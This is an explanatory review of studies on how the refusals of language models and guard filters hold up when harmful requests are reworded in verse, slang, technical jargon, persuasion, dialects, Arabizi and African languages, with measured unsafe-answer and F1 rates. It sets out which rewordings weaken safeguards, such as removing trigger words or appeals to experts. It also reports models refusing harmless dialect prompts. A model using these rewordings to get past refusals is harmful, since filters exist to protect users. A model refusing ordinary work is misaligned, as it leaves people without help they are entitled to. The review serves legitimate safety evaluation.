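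Refusals are unusually uniform in wording. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected two models' replies to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of the replies to harmless instructions and more than 20% of the replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3 8B's replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

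The researchers call this an outlier mode, a narrow pattern far from the model's usual output that barely depends on what the user asked. They trained Llama-3 8B to respond to harmful prompts with either a fixed refusal, a fixed unrelated sentence, or a safe reply written for that prompt. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps and also gave them in response to new harmful prompts. In this test, learning to refuse looked much like learning to repeat an arbitrary sentence whenever a prompt seemed harmful.

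Further training can also easily overwrite such a pattern. After safety training with fixed refusals, Llama-3 8B gave harmful replies to 41.9% of AdvBench requests. Further training on 10,000 harmless instructions raised this to 79.8%. When the safety training used replies written for each prompt, the rate rose less, from 35.1% to 60.6%. Those replies were also longer and more varied, and Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues did not establish which of these differences mattered.

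The study examined forgetting and did not reword any requests, so its connection with registers is indirect. If a model has learned to give a stock refusal in response to a rough signal of harm, it has little other basis for refusing when a new wording fails to set off that signal. A model that had learned to explain what is wrong with each request might have more basis for refusing, but testing this would require comparing its responses to the same requests in different wordings.

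### What fails when the request is in verse

In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which features of verse matter. They used Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and turned off its reasoning mode.

The study used 1,197 harmful prose prompts from a public test set and 1,200 verse versions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. Three judge models labelled the replies, and people checked the labels. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 125 of the prose prompts (10.44%) and 563 of the verse ones (46.92%), a register gap of about 36 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 was instructed to mask the requests as well as put them into verse, so the vocabulary changed along with the form. The verse prompts were also 3.3 times as long on average.

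The researchers then used ablation, which means removing one component at a time to see what changes. They took 30 pairs of prompts, removed one poetic device from the verse that had produced unsafe answers, and added the same device to the prose that the model had refused. They did this for sound effects such as alliteration, for word choice, word order, rhyme, metre, stanza form and imagery, and then for some combinations. On average, changing one device altered the safety label in about 16% of cases in either direction, and no single device was decisive.

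Removing rhyme turned 5 of the 30 unsafe answers into refusals, and adding it to the prose turned 7 of the 30 refusals into unsafe answers. The researchers attribute those 7 unsafe answers to changes in vocabulary rather than to rhyme itself. When they looked at the prompts, they found that making the lines rhyme had meant replacing words that typically lead to a refusal with rhyming synonyms.

They then tested word choice directly. In one condition, they moved the explicit harmful terms from the prose into the matching poems. In the other, they swapped only fairly neutral words. Moving the harmful terms consistently changed whether the answers were safe, but swapping neutral words did not. This makes missing trigger words a better explanation than metre or rhyme, because a poem can keep its form and still lose much of its effect once the usual words return. The result also fits Zhang, Zandsalimy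 and Sushmita's finding that refusals drop when the word naming a harm is removed.

Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude more broadly that unsafe answers result from a lack of harmful vocabulary combined with a build-up of stylistic irregularities. In one example, the model still gave an unsafe answer after they removed several poetic devices, and refused only when almost nothing poetic was left. Their data aren't enough to determine how much each factor contributes. They don't report how many labels changed in the vocabulary test, and 30 pairs is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 30 runs from about 6% to 35%, and for 7 out of 30 from about 10% to 42%, so the apparent difference between removing and adding rhyme may be due to chance.

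In the last part of the study, the researchers examined attention, the mechanism by which a model gives weight to earlier tokens when it produces the next one. For the first 50 tokens of each reply, they recorded how much weight went to different parts of the prompt, such as figurative language, the harmful instruction and punctuation. They condensed these measurements into 72 numbers per prompt and used them to train probes, which are simple classifiers that test whether a piece of information can be recovered from a model's internal state.

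A probe on Qwen3-14B distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Two other probes predicted whether the reply would be unsafe, with about 67% accuracy among the prose prompts and 66% among the verse, where guessing would give roughly 50%. More complex classifiers did no better. The model clearly processes verse differently from prose, so its failures do not come from overlooking the form, but that difference reveals little about whether it will refuse.

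The near-perfect result for verse is less impressive than it looks, because punctuation and line breaks were the strongest clue and poems have many line breaks. The model may still have an internal signal of harm despite the weak results for safety. Sorokoletova and colleagues point out that the relevant processing may happen outside attention, and the signals that Chua and colleagues measured come from the model's combined internal state at each layer. Measuring those signals on verse would help show whether a model fails to recognise the harm in a poem or recognises it and answers anyway. The ablations suggest that it fails to recognise the harm, but they come from one mid-sized model with its reasoning turned off, and the researchers did not check whether other models behave the same way.

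## Slang, coded vocabulary and specialist jargon

Slang and jargon mainly change a request's vocabulary, so they show more directly than verse does whether refusals depend on particular words. So far, technical wording has weakened refusals more consistently than slang has.

### How SORRY-Bench varies the wording

Most of the figures come from the SORRY-Bench test set. Xie and colleagues built its topic list by merging those of ten earlier safety datasets. GPT-4 sorted the old requests into the merged list, and the researchers reviewed the requests that did not fit, adding or splitting topics until four of them agreed the list was complete. The 44 topics range from hate speech and fraud to unqualified legal advice. The older datasets had about three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm, so the researchers wrote new requests to balance the topics.

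The base requests are all commands. The 20 rewordings fall into four groups:

- six writing styles: questions, slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, role-play and misspellings
- five kinds of persuasion, such as a logical argument or the claimed approval of an expert
- four codes and ciphers, including Morse code
- five translations, into Chinese, French, Malayalam, Marathi and Tamil

Xie and colleagues call the unsafe-response rate the fulfilment rate, and it includes some answers that aren't dangerous. Most models give legal advice when asked. GPT-4o also answers most questions about adult topics, which OpenAI's published rules have allowed since May 2024. A fulfilment rate of 30% therefore doesn't mean that a model helps with 30% of requests involving crimes. This problem affects comparisons between wordings less, because the topics stay the same.

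### The 2024 results

Xie and colleagues tested eight models on all 20 rewordings. This table gives each model's fulfilment rate for the base requests, followed by the change in percentage points for four of the writing styles.

| Model | Base requests | Slang | Uncommon dialects | Technical terms | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +12 | +14 | +19 | +5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +3 | +6 | +15 | +4 |
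| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +5 | +3 | +10 | −4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +9 | +10 | +10 | +8 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | −4 | −4 | +17 | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −4 | −1 | +13 | +19 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | −11 | 0 | +16 | +30 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 0 | +12 | +8 | +28 |

Slang raised the rate for four models, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. With 440 requests, a change of 3 or 4 points is only 13 to 18 answers, which could be chance. The clearest increases were for GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, the most capable open model in the group. This fits mismatched generalization, which predicts larger gaps in models that understand a register well. Mistral 7B's rate fell by 11 points. It may have failed to understand the slang, understood and refused, or given a chatty reply with nothing usable in it.

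Technical terms were the only writing style that raised the rate for all eight models, by 8 to 19 points.

These models are now old, so the results are mainly useful as a baseline. They show that "informal or unusual wording" is too broad a category, because Mistral 7B's answer rate fell 11 points for requests in slang but rose 16 points for technical language and 30 points for role-play.

### The 2026 audit

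In November 2026, Latif and colleagues published results for the same 20 rewordings on 17 configurations of newer models, some of which were the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. The fulfilment rates come from SORRY-Bench's judge model, which counted far more answers as fulfilment than the audit's other judge.

| Model | Base requests | Average of six writing styles | Average of five persuasion styles |
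|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 19.9% | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 23.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1% | 24.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2% | 34.2% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.6% | 39.0% | 88.0% |

Slang was the worst of the 20 rewordings for GPT-5.5, which fulfilled 26.1% of the slang requests. This figure and the average in the table imply that the other five writing styles averaged about 17.9%, less than a percentage point above the base requests. Slang therefore accounts for about two-thirds of GPT-5.5's total increase across the six writing styles.

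The increase with slang is probably not chance. About 115 of 440 slang requests were fulfilled, compared with about 75 in the base wording. It isn't possible to tell from the published rates which responses changed. Even in the least favourable case, where all 75 became refusals and 115 other requests were fulfilled instead, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 200 times. However, slang was the highest of 20 results, and the highest of many results tends to overstate the true effect. Latif and colleagues also warn that they may not have used the same settings for the base and reworded requests.

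Some of the increase may come from OpenAI's filters rather than the model. On the base requests, OpenAI blocked 37 prompts and GPT-5.5 returned an empty answer to another 54. Latif and colleagues counted all of these as safe. If the filters block fewer harmful requests written in slang, more of them reach the model, and the fulfilment rate can rise even if the model refuses them as reliably as it does the base requests.

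For the two Claude models, the averages across writing styles barely changed. An average can hide a problem with slang if another style makes the model more cautious. In 2024, for example, six of the eight models answered fewer requests phrased as questions. For both Claude models, logical arguments raised the rate more than slang or any other rewording, to 57.6% for Sonnet 5 and 58.5% for Opus 4.8.

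On average, persuasion did not make GPT-5.5 answer more requests than it did in their base form, which is partly why slang could be its worst rewording. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, shows a similar pattern. Its worst rewording was originally an appeal to authority, at 58.8%. After Latif and colleagues retrained it for safety, its average under persuasion fell to 15.7%, below its base rate of 19.0%, and slang became its worst rewording, at 23.4%.

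The claim that slang defeats refusals is therefore too strong. In the clearest recent case, slang raised the share of requests the model fulfilled by about 9 percentage points, and the model still didn't fulfil almost three-quarters of them. A developer with a limited budget would gain more by making the Claude models or the small open models resistant to persuasion. For a model that already resists persuasion, slang may be the larger remaining weakness.

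The results for the smallest models need more caution. Qwen2.5-1.5B's average rose by 11 points across the writing styles, but that average includes role-play and technical terms, which had larger effects than slang on several small models in 2024.

A slang rewording can make a sentence casual but keep the word for the crime, or it can replace that word. The experiments on trigger words suggest that replacing the word should matter more, but a single rate for slang combines both kinds of rewording.

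### Failing to understand and failing to refuse

People use coded vocabulary in place of the important word so that outsiders or automatic filters miss it. On social media this is often called algospeak. Across seven language models, *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) found that heavier coding made terms harder to detect but also harder to understand.

To see what can go wrong, it helps to separate two steps. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, describe the verdict of a safety judge as

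verdict = g(h(x), s)

Here x is the message, h(x) is the judge's interpretation of its meaning and severity, s is the safety policy, and g applies that policy to the interpretation. The failure is in h if the judge doesn't recognize a code word, and in g if it recognizes the word but wrongly accepts the message.

The same two steps apply to a chatbot deciding whether to refuse. A chatbot that misreads a code word is unlikely to give useful help. But if a guard model misreads the word, it lets the message through, and a chatbot that interprets the word correctly may then give the user a competent harmful answer.

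A model can appear safe because it doesn't understand a request, as tests with ciphers show. In the 2024 tests, Mistral 7B's fulfilment rate fell from 67% to almost zero when requests were in code. Xie and colleagues report that most models couldn't follow such requests and often wrote nonsense, which counts as refusal. GPT-4o could read two of the four codes, and its fulfilment rate for requests in those two rose by 12 and 16 percentage points. A low fulfilment rate for requests in obscure slang may be just as misleading.

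### What models know about young people's slang

Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, directly tested understanding of 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha, which they define as people born between 2010 and 2024. Mehta belongs to that generation. The expressions came from games, social media and videos. The researchers asked four models what each expression meant, how its meaning changed between platforms, and whether it could be harmful. They gave similar tasks to 24 people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators.

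| Task | Ages 11 to 14 | Parents | Moderators | Claude | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic meaning | 98.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 68.1% | 64.2% | 62.4% | 58.3% |
| Changes with context | 96.0% | 42.0% | 45.0% | 56.2% | 52.3% | 48.7% | 42.1% |
| Possible harm | 92.0% | 35.0% | 38.0% | 42.3% | 38.4% | 36.2% | 32.5% |

The models did about as well as the adults. They knew the basic meaning of most expressions but often missed how people could use them to hurt others. For example, "Let him cook" can be sincere praise for a skilled player or mockery of someone about to lose.

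The researchers used young people's interpretations as the standard for correct answers, which makes the young people's near-perfect scores less surprising. The researchers also gave the models an advantage by telling them that the test was about safety. In ordinary use, nothing would prompt the models to look for a hidden insult.

This study is often relevant to moderation, where the message itself does the harm. It can't show that slang makes a chatbot answer harmful requests, because Mehta and Giunchiglia didn't send any. A model could fail to recognise an insult and still refuse a request for help with bullying. To test whether slang affects refusal, a researcher would first check that a model can define each term, then run a paired test using only the terms it knows. Any increase in unsafe answers would then be a failure to refuse rather than a failure to understand.

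Later work on young users has mostly looked at broader risks. In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a set of 12,449 conversation snippets, some from real chats that 15 young people had agreed to share and the rest written by a language model. They tested how well existing filters detected the risky snippets and reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a filter catches most risks and raises few false alarms. The existing filters scored between 0.09 and 0.73, and a model they trained on this data scored 0.88.

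Vocabulary may have little to do with these low scores. The risks include emotional dependence on a chatbot, which developers did not design general filters to detect. A filter can interpret every word of such a conversation correctly and still pass it because its policy has no category for emotional dependence.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 prompts about risks to children and varies the age, mood and register of the simulated child users. A clinical psychologist reviewed prompts on mental health and rated 73% of them very realistic. Seven leading models gave unacceptable responses to between 2% and 58% of the full set. The prompts have no matching plain versions, so these rates don't measure how much the children's way of writing mattered. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), simulated children rephrase questions in several ways, including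 with euphemisms and code words.

Children can also describe danger in ordinary words that filters aren't designed to detect. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 17 safety classification schemes and found no category for a child revealing that someone else is hurting them. They found the same gap in Arabic safety tests. They then sent five invented disclosures to six chat services. In one, a child asked how to keep a friend's abuse secret, and all six services recognised the harm and refused. When a child mentioned being hurt while asking for help with homework, none responded adequately. Five prompts are too few to measure how common such failures are, but the study does show why knowing more slang would not be enough to protect young users.

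Few researchers have tested whether proposed safeguards work. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI. For most of the risks in those studies, researchers had suggested a safeguard but not built it, and they had evaluated even fewer safeguards than they had built.

### Words that change after training

A language model learns vocabulary from text written before its developers collected the training data. Slang that was common by then may appear thousands of times in the pretraining data but hardly ever in the refusal training examples. This is an example of mismatched generalization, and developers can respond by adding refusal training examples that use the slang.

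They can't do that for a word that nobody has used yet. When the word appears later, the model hasn't learned it, so the first problem is understanding rather than refusal. A chatbot may be able to work out the meaning from the rest of the message, the user's explanation or a web search. It then has the information to answer, but its training included no refusals containing the word. A separate filter that receives only the original message may not be able to work out the meaning.

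An old word with a new meaning can be harder to handle than an invented one. A system can at least detect that an invented word is rare, but it already has a confident, outdated interpretation of a familiar word whose meaning has changed. One of Mehta and Giunchiglia's examples is "L", which began as a gaming term for a loss and became a way to attack someone's status. When abbreviations had shifted in meaning, AI systems identified the current use 32% of the time and human moderators 28%.

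Alloula and colleagues tested whether explaining a new term helps judge models classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Their NovelPrompts set has 194 safe and unsafe English prompts containing slang or references from after July 2024, near the end of the judges' training data. Annotators wrote the prompts so that their safety was hard to judge without knowing the new term. Thirteen judge models classified each prompt with no explanation, with a short explanation of the term, and with an explanation taken from a different prompt.

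The correct explanation raised F1 by 0.06 on average, an improvement of about 10%. Some smaller models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, then did about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Irrelevant explanations made little difference, so the improvement did not come simply from the extra text. The effect varied by judge. F1 rose by 0.09 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, while Qwen3 did slightly worse.

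An improvement of 0.06, or about 10%, implies that the average score rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.66 with the explanation. Many errors remained even when the judges were given the definition. The judges may have misinterpreted the prompt as a whole, or drawn the line in a different place from the human annotators.

In a second set of 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of local slang and events did not consistently help. Alloula and colleagues think that most of the judges already knew the terms. Only about 3% of the words in that set were missing from a large sample of web text, compared with 25% in NovelPrompts. The judges also changed their verdicts more often when a prompt contained rarer words. A glossary therefore seems most useful for new terms, and developers can update it without retraining the model.

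Slang tests go out of date because later models can learn the expressions from the published list or from articles that explain them. A smaller gap on an old test may mean that developers have improved refusals in slang generally, or only that the test's terms now appear in the training data. To tell these apart, researchers need to keep testing with new terms and record when each one came into use.

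### Specialist jargon and signs of expertise

Jargon is usually more stable than slang, and models learn much of it from scientific papers, manuals and textbooks. Misunderstanding is therefore a less likely explanation for the 2024 results, in which every model fulfilled more requests when the wording was technical. At least two other explanations remain.

Technical terms may be less likely to trigger a refusal. The everyday name for something dangerous appears in many harmful requests, while its scientific name appears mostly in textbooks and professional discussions.

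Technical wording may also make the user seem to have a legitimate reason for asking. Pharmacists, security engineers and toxicologists all need information that other people could use to cause harm, and their vocabulary is evidence of who they are. Suppose that 1 in 100 people asking about a certain drug means harm. If half of the legitimate users use its technical name but only 5% of the malicious ones do, then only about 1 in 1,000 people who use the name means harm. It is therefore reasonable for a model to be more helpful to users who use the technical name.

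The inference fails if malicious users learn the vocabulary. If they use the technical name as often as everyone else does, the proportion goes back to 1 in 100 and the wording is no longer evidence of intent. Chatbots make the vocabulary easier to learn because they can explain it to anyone who asks.

The evidence that models respond to apparent expertise is mixed. In Xie and colleagues' tests, claiming an expert's approval raised fulfilment by 16 to 61 points, much more than technical terms did. But logical arguments that didn't rely on an expert raised it by similar amounts on most models, so persuasion in general may matter more than expertise. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita found that single words suggesting a professional purpose did not measurably reduce refusals in a small Qwen model. The absence of trigger words therefore explains the effect of jargon at least as well as apparent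 expertise does.

Newer models may be less sensitive to technical wording. Latif and colleagues published only an average for the six writing styles, but slang was GPT-5.5's worst rewording at 26.1%, so its rate for technical terms can't have been higher. The gap is therefore no more than about 9 points, compared with 19 for GPT-4o in 2024. This comparison is rough because the test settings differed.

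It is also unclear how a judge should treat a request that sounds professional. In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues told the judges to ignore professional, research and fictional framing and to consider only whether the answer made harm to a child easier. That rule is sensible when every prompt involves a risk to a child, but it would mark many useful answers as failures if applied to requests from a hospital or a security company.

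Such organisations could write their own policy, but a judge may not follow it. When Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of unsafe content, the judges changed an average of 5% of their verdicts on the multilingual prompts, although the new definitions required changes to more than 15%. They followed the new rules more than twice as well when the researchers replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2". The judges could evidently apply the rules, but in a task about safety they relied on the boundary they had learned in training. If a hospital tells its filter to allow detailed questions about overdoses, the filter may keep blocking them, even when staff use clear clinical language.

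## Regional dialects and mixed languages

Unlike slang, a regional dialect changes grammar and spelling as well as words, and its speakers share references that outsiders may miss. Speakers of Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, can leave out "I" and can add the particle "lah" to soften a statement. Singlish is a creole, a language that developed from contact between several others, and it blends English with Malay, Tamil and Hokkien, a Chinese language. Many people also code-mix, switching languages within a conversation or even a sentence.

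Because all of this changes together, it is hard to tell why a model fails to refuse a request in a dialect. The model may also be bad at the dialect. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) compared 16 models on translation from English into 16 Arabic dialects. Most wrote good Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, but many could not reliably produce the requested dialect. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) found that models usually answered questions slightly more accurately in one Arabic dialect than in a less prestigious one.

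The SORRY-Bench tests are still among the few direct comparisons of harmful requests in standard English and in dialect. Five of eight older models fulfilled more of these requests when they were written in uncommon dialects. Much of the newer work on dialects measures something else, such as refusals of harmless requests or the accuracy of guard models. Zhou and colleagues found no clear increase in unsafe responses when they mixed Chinese and English.

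### Dialect compared with a stated identity

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether models treat users who state their identity differently from users whose dialect only suggests it. They collected over 24,000 responses from two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. Each prompt contained the beginning of a Wikipedia sentence about gender, race, religion or politics and asked for a one-sentence response.

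In three conditions, the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In two others, the user gave no introduction but wrote the instruction in African American English or Singlish. The control was a plain instruction in standard American English, which the researchers also treated as the implicit White profile.

Qwen never refused, so the results below are all from Gemma, with 2,201 prompts per condition. In a hard refusal, the model says that it can't or won't answer. In a soft refusal, it asks for the full prompt or more context instead of completing the sentence.

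| Condition | Soft refusals | Hard refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Stated Black identity | 28.6% | 0.3% |
| Stated White identity | 20.0% | 0.7% |
| Stated Singaporean identity | 18.5% | 0.3% |
| African American English | 5.3% | 0.1% |
| Standard English control | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| Singlish | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Haq and Saldías call the drop in the refusal rate from 28.6% to 5.3% a "dialect jailbreak". But the rate was 4.3% for users who wrote standard English and said nothing about themselves, so African American English did not lower refusals below the ordinary level. Refusals rose when users stated their race. Even users who said they were White had a rate of 20.0%, about 9 points lower than the rate for those who said they were Black.

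Singlish had a lower rate than the control, but the study used only one instruction in each dialect, so the effect could come from that particular sentence. The researchers, rather than native speakers, drafted the instructions with the help of language models and checked them against descriptions by linguists. The rest of each prompt stayed in standard English.

The prompts were also harmless. A typical one was the start of a sentence about criticism of anarchism, which a model has no good reason to refuse to finish. Nearly all of these refusals were therefore wrong, so fewer refusals means better service.

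The argument that dialect also weakened safety rests on the tone of the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers to Singlish prompts were 0.016 more negative about their subjects than answers to the White profiles, and answers to African American English prompts were 0.006 more negative. These differences are small, and a more negative answer about a politician's conviction may just be more informative. The researchers quote one blunt phrase as a reply to a dialect prompt, but it appears in their appendix as a reply to the control. They leave the question of whether dialect affects refusals of malicious requests to future work.

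### Guard models in Singapore's languages

RabakBench contains harmful text, but it tests guard models rather than refusals. To build it, Chua, Tan and colleagues (*Lost in Localization*, 2025) collected Singlish comments from local web forums and turned some of them into questions for a chatbot. Language models then wrote more examples designed to fool five existing filters, and a human reviewer discarded any that made no sense or didn't fit local usage. The result was 1,341 Singlish texts, about 22% of them written by models.

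Three language models then labelled each text by majority vote. The researchers chose these models because, on a sample of 50 texts, their labels agreed best with those of six people fluent in Singlish. Finally, GPT-4o mini translated everything into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, guided by 20 translations per language that local language professionals had written or approved. Much of the Singlish therefore comes from real forum users, while the other three versions are machine translations.

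The researchers tested 13 guard models. These are the F1 scores of seven of them, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Guard model | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 82 | 87 | 82 | 77 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79 | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| WildGuard 7B | 79 | 69 | 39 | 2 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 67 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 61 | 54 | 66 | 74 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 55 | 53 | 53 | 47 |
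| Perspective API | 38 | 50 | 24 | 1 |

A company that used WildGuard in Singapore would have reasonable protection in Singlish and almost none in Tamil. Scores on this set mainly reflect how much harm a filter misses, so a high score is less informative than a low one. Because 76.6% of the texts are harmful, a filter that flagged every message would score about 87, higher than the average of any of the 13 filters.

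Chua, Tan and colleagues contrast WildGuard's average of 47 with the 86 that its developers reported on English test sets. Most of that drop comes from Malay and Tamil, because WildGuard still scored 79 in Singlish. The English test sets also contain different texts, so the 7-point difference between Singlish and English does not isolate the effect of register. The researchers used five models to find difficult examples, which makes the set harder for those models by design. Four of the five, including those from OpenAI and AWS, were among the 13 guard models tested.

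Some errors came from cultural references rather than unfamiliar words. In Singlish, talking about jumping onto the train tracks is a common way to express frustration, but most of the filters flagged it as a serious risk of self-harm.

### Opposite errors in image filters

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) compared the same content in standard English and in dialect. GPT-5.4 rewrote each of 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless image descriptions in five dialects. No native speaker wrote or checked the dialect versions. Instead, another model translated them back into standard English, and automatic scores for toxicity and meaning barely changed.

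The study tested filters that protect image generators, so it contains no refusals by a chatbot. Three of the filters read only the text:

| Variety of English | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts flagged by LatentGuard | Harmful prompts flagged by OpenAI's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
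| Singaporean | 21.3% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T, an open-source classifier, flagged far more harmless prompts in Chicano and African American English than in standard English, but fewer in Jamaican English. OpenAI's filter missed 70% of harmful prompts in standard English and slightly more in most of the dialects, so dialect explains only a small part of its failure to catch them. LatentGuard caught more harmful prompts in dialect, which is an improvement for a safety filter, although Kim and colleagues describe it as flagging too many. The real problem was that it also flagged more harmless prompts in some dialects, for example 8.1% in African American English compared with 3.8% in standard English.

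Filters may react to any unusual text, so the researchers repeated the test with random typing errors. They added errors to each standard prompt until a text encoder's numerical representation of it had shifted as far as it had for the dialect version. These errors barely changed how often NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts, so it was reacting to features of the dialects. The result for OpenAI's filter is less clear. Its detection rate for harmful prompts was 4.6 percentage points lower in Jamaican English, but typing errors alone lowered the rate by 2.8 points.

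OpenAI's filter also caught a smaller share of harmful prompts in Bavarian (24.1%) than in standard German (31.9%), and in Egyptian Arabic (25.2%) than in standard Arabic (27.7%).

The researchers then trained the type of classifier behind NSFW-T on different mixtures of prompts. When it was trained only on standard English, its false alarm rate in a dialect differed from its rate in standard English by 11.5 points on average. When dialects made up 1% of the training set, or roughly 40 prompts, the difference fell to about 0.1 points. This is good evidence that missing data caused the problem in this classifier. The problem would probably be harder to fix in practice, because GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, and real speakers vary more.

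### Harmful requests in Arabic dialects

For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) recruited regional teams of native speakers to write 24,051 harmful and harmless prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and in Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan Arabic. The study tested refusals and guard models.

The researchers tested refusals by sending 500 of the prompts to seven chat models. The unsafe-response rate ranged from 0.2% for Qwen3.6-plus to 4.6% for GPT-4o-mini. The true rates are probably higher, because the judge model agreed with a human annotator on only 77.7% of a sample of replies and tended to miss harmful ones. The results suggest that these models usually handle harmful Arabic prompts safely. But about half of the harmful prompts in the full dataset are in standard Arabic, and the researchers do not give separate rates for each dialect, so the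 results can't show whether dialect makes a difference.

Judge models can also mistake harmless responses for unsafe ones. *Jais 2* (2026) repeated an earlier evaluation in which models had seemed much less safe in Arabic than in English. People read a sample of the responses and found that many the judge had labelled unsafe were harmless.

The best classifier in the study by Zaghouani and colleagues, used as a guard model, reached an F1 of 0.96 in standard Arabic and 0.85 in Moroccan Arabic. They suggest that the classifier was pretrained on little North African Arabic. This explanation does not account for its score of 0.95 in Algerian Arabic, another North African variety, although the dataset has less than half as many Algerian examples as Moroccan ones.

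Many people type Arabic in Latin letters, a style called Arabizi, and this can weaken a model's refusals more than dialect does. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) tested five open models on 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts, each in several written forms. Refusals of harmful prompts generally fell only mildly in Egyptian and Levantine Arabic. In Arabizi, Qwen2.5 7B refused 30.0% of the harmful prompts and the smaller Qwen2.5 3B refused 22.9%. The prompts were artificial conversions rather than the work of native speakers, and annotators judged about a quarter of the Arabizi sample unnatural or wrong.

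Llama 3 8B refused far more of the harmful Arabizi prompts (83.8%), but it also refused 49.6% of the harmless ones, so it was partly refusing Arabizi itself. In *Mizan*, a test of Iraqi Arabic (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a more strictly safety-trained version of a recent model also consistently refused harmless questions that only tested whether it understood the dialect.

Zbib and colleagues also gave their five models extra refusal training, using harmful requests in standard Arabic. Afterwards, each model refused about 90% or more of the harmful prompts in a test set that was mostly standard Arabic. In Arabizi, the refusal rate rose for every model but still ranged from 35% to 89%. Refusals learned in one form carried over only in part, as mismatched generalization predicts. Training a model on refusals in Arabizi would be the most direct way to check whether missing examples were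 the cause, but the researchers did not do this.

Children's Arabic adds further difficulties because children mix dialect with English and refer to sensitive subjects indirectly, as Egal and Taskin point out in their study of how chat services respond when a child reveals abuse. They wrote their five test messages themselves, based on research into how children disclose harm. No children took part, and the study has no results for separate dialects. It tested the replies of complete chat services rather than guard models alone. Refusal would also be the wrong measure of success here. The top score required an open, non-leading question about what had happened, and none of the 30 replies contained one.

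### Refusals and incoherent answers

As with ciphers, a model that struggles with a language may seem safe because its answers are confused. A test that counts only refusals records these answers as failures, which can make the model seem unsafe.

Zbib and colleagues checked how often this happened by having people read 300 responses, including 44 replies to harmful prompts that were not effective refusals. Of these 44, 25 were harmful, 9 combined a refusal with some harmful content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user towards something safe. A falling refusal rate in this sample would therefore overstate the harm, although more than half of the 44 replies were harmful. Only ten of them were to Arabizi prompts, too few to show whether confusion is more common with Arabizi.

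In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) reports some of the lowest refusal rates for any language. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of 14 harmful requests in English, but only about 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with around 2 million speakers. Faruna wrote the requests directly in each language, and native speakers did not review them.

These figures may be unreliable for three reasons. The English requests were blunt, while the others came with a cultural or historical setting, so the framing changed along with the language. The program that counted refusals searched for English phrases such as "I can't", so it could have counted a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. With only 14 requests, the difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three answers.

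Faruna also defines a measure of how much refusal behaviour is lost in each language:

share of refusals lost = 1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English)

For Igala, this gives 1 − 35/90, or about 0.61. The published value is 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates. The published values for the other three languages are also differences between rates, so all four are better read as percentage-point differences.

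*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger dataset, with about 2,000 prompts in each of ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Wolof and Zulu. The model Grok 3 generated situations specific to each country, along with two harmful and two harmless English prompts for each situation. Native speakers checked the situations and labelled the prompts. Google's translation service then translated the prompts, and annotators corrected the results. The prompts are likely to sound more natural than raw machine translation, but native speakers did not write them from scratch.

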